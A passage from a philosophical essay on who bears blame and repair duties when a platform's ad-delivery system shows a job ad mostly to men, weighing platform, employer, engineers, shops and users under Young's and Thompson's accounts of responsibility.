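Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, argue that the liability model is less narrow than Young claims, because it can hold many contributors liable at once. Suppose two people each light a fire, and the fires join and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Both people are liable. Likewise, blaming a factory owner doesn't excuse the companies that demand ever lower prices.

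Barry and Ferracioli's objection to Young's own model is more damaging. Since her model treats responsibility as only forward-looking, they ask whether she would disregard 20 years in which people could have helped and did not. If so, people have less reason to act now. But if she would hold the failure against them, her model becomes much more like the one she wanted to supplement.

### Four tests for five parties

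Blame ordinarily requires knowledge and control. Young's account also gives us reason to ask who benefits from a process and who has the power to change it. The table applies these tests to the logistics ad before anyone has published an audit.

| Party | Knowledge | Control | Benefit | Ability to repair at reasonable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Knows its own bids, but not which job ads they beat | Its own bids | New customers | Very little, because other shops would win many of the same views |
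| Employer | May see how many men and women viewed the ad, but not why | The ad's content, its budget and where else it appears | Cheap applications | Some, by advertising elsewhere too |
| Users | Rarely know that their clicks affect what others see | Their own clicks | Ads that interest them | Almost none alone |
| Engineers | Know the objective and may be able to test for skew | The design, within limits that managers set | Their pay | Good, if managers agree |
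| Platform | Can examine its records of auctions and views | The objective and the auction's rules | Revenue from the ads | Good, though advertisers may pay more |

The platform is the clearest case, because it scores high on all four tests of responsibility. An individual user bears little responsibility on any of them, because one click among millions barely changes a prediction. The other three parties are harder to judge.

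The shop helps to cause the skew and benefits from its bids, but it doesn't know which ads it displaces and can't fix the problem by withdrawing. It would gain just as much from outbidding a shoe company as from outbidding an employer. Benefit is therefore weak evidence of blame, but it matters when deciding who should pay for a remedy. The platform earns money from the auctions that produce the skew, which is a good reason for it to bear some of the cost.

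The engineers may understand the model better than anyone else but lack the authority to change its objective. They could say they had no choice, but Thompson points out that officials who say this usually mean they disliked their options. An engineer who can't change the objective may still be able to compare results for men and women and report a gap. If a manager then ignores the report, the manager deserves most of the blame for what follows.

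The employer has little influence over the model or the auction, but it can reach the women who were not shown its ad in another way. It may therefore have a duty to help repair a harm it is not to blame for.

How much the platform should spend on a correction is debatable. A rise in advertisers' costs like the 12% that Imana and colleagues measured seems a modest price for fairer access to a job, especially if the platform pays some of it. But if the correction shows the ad to fewer men without reaching more women, even a small cost is hard to justify.

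### The defence that a platform is only a mirror

A platform could accept all of this and still deny that it did anything wrong. It might compare itself to an auctioneer, whom nobody blames when collectors pay more for landscapes than for portraits. It could argue that clicks show what interests users, bids show how much advertisers will pay for their attention, and the platform applies one formula to everyone without adding any preference of its own. If it changed the result, it would be deciding which jobs women ought to see, and making advertisers who had done nothing wrong pay for the change.

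The defence that a platform only reflects other people's preferences is strongest when competition between advertisers causes the skew, since a shop that pays more to reach women isn't prejudiced against them. It is weakest when the platform learns from prejudice. Few people would excuse a recruitment agency that sent a client only white candidates because the client preferred them.

Even when users' behaviour is innocent, what a platform learns from it depends on what the platform counts. In LinkedIn's 2018 figures, women looked clearly less promising than men if a system counted applications, but almost equally promising if it counted hires. The company has to choose which to count, and that choice affects who sees the jobs.

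The platform can fairly argue that choosing an objective is not in itself a fault, because every objective favours somebody. That defence is not enough if the company has reason to believe that another objective would serve its users about as well and treat them more equally, but doesn't try it.

The comparison with an auctioneer also fails because bidders in a saleroom can watch one another. On the platform, the shop sees only its own results, the employer sees only its own bill, and each user sees only one screen. Only the company can put the bids, predictions and lost auctions together. Thompson argues that people who know about a harmful defect in an organisation, and have the power to correct it, may be responsible for the harm if they leave it alone. The company might reply that it has never examined the records it owns, but whether that excuses it depends on whether it had reason to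 look.

### What people owe once an audit is published

A published audit gives the company a reason to check its system for discrimination. Thompson rejects ignorance as an excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. In his view, executives needn't have foreseen the specific mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. After Ali and colleagues published their experiments in 2019, Facebook could no longer reasonably claim not to know that a job ad with neutral settings might reach mostly men.

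An audit doesn't show how the platform delivered the ads it left out, and the company may have good reasons to doubt the audit's methods. The company can settle many of those doubts by checking its own records. It therefore takes less evidence to justify a duty to measure than to justify blame or an expensive repair. Checking for differences by sex is usually easy when the company already records users' sex, but checking for differences by race is harder.

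Suppose the logistics ad ran in January, outsiders published an audit of similar ads in June, and the company's own figures confirmed the skew in September. The company's blame for January depends on the warnings it had at the time, not on what it learned later. If it ignores the audit, it is negligent from June onwards. If it keeps the same system after September without a good reason, it is knowingly tolerating the harm.

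The duty to repair doesn't depend on that history in the same way. Young notes that the law sometimes holds people liable for accidental damage that their property causes, even if they couldn't have prevented it. A platform may likewise owe a remedy for a harm it couldn't have foreseen. It can't easily compensate the women who missed the January ad, because nobody knows which of them would have applied, but it can show the ad again if the job is still open and change how it delivers the next one.

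The employer can read the audit too. When the employer asked for a mixed audience in January, it had no particular reason to expect anything else. After June it knows that neutral settings may not be enough. It can't inspect the auctions, but it can look at any figures the platform provides on who saw the ad.

The employer can also advertise elsewhere. If an association of women in logistics charges $20 to reach a thousand members, the employer could reach 2,000 more women for $40. That would bring the number of women to 6,000, the same as the number of men, provided the two groups of women don't overlap. A company that hires every month would struggle to justify refusing to do this. A café that hires one person a year has less of an obligation, and might put a notice on a free local site. An employer that could easily do more but runs the same ad in the same way is partly to blame for the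 next skewed audience. Barry and Ferracioli's example of the fires suggests that this doesn't reduce the platform's share of the blame.

The other parties owe less, and most of what they owe requires cooperation. Shops could support a rule that job ads compete only with other job ads, which would remove the shops' bids from the calculation. Users could share data with auditors. Engineers could record what they find and whom they tell.

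A shared duty is easy to neglect, so Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for finding and correcting defects in an organisation. They must be independent enough to criticise the organisation, and they must know enough about how it works. These requirements can conflict, as Guidehouse's reliance on Meta's data shows.

Thompson's proposal also helps answer the objection that Young's model excuses past failures to act. If the company gives a named manager the job of comparing job ads' audiences by sex, along with the staff and data to do it, and she never does, she is to blame for that failure. If the company never gives anyone the job after the audit, the executives who could have assigned it are to blame.
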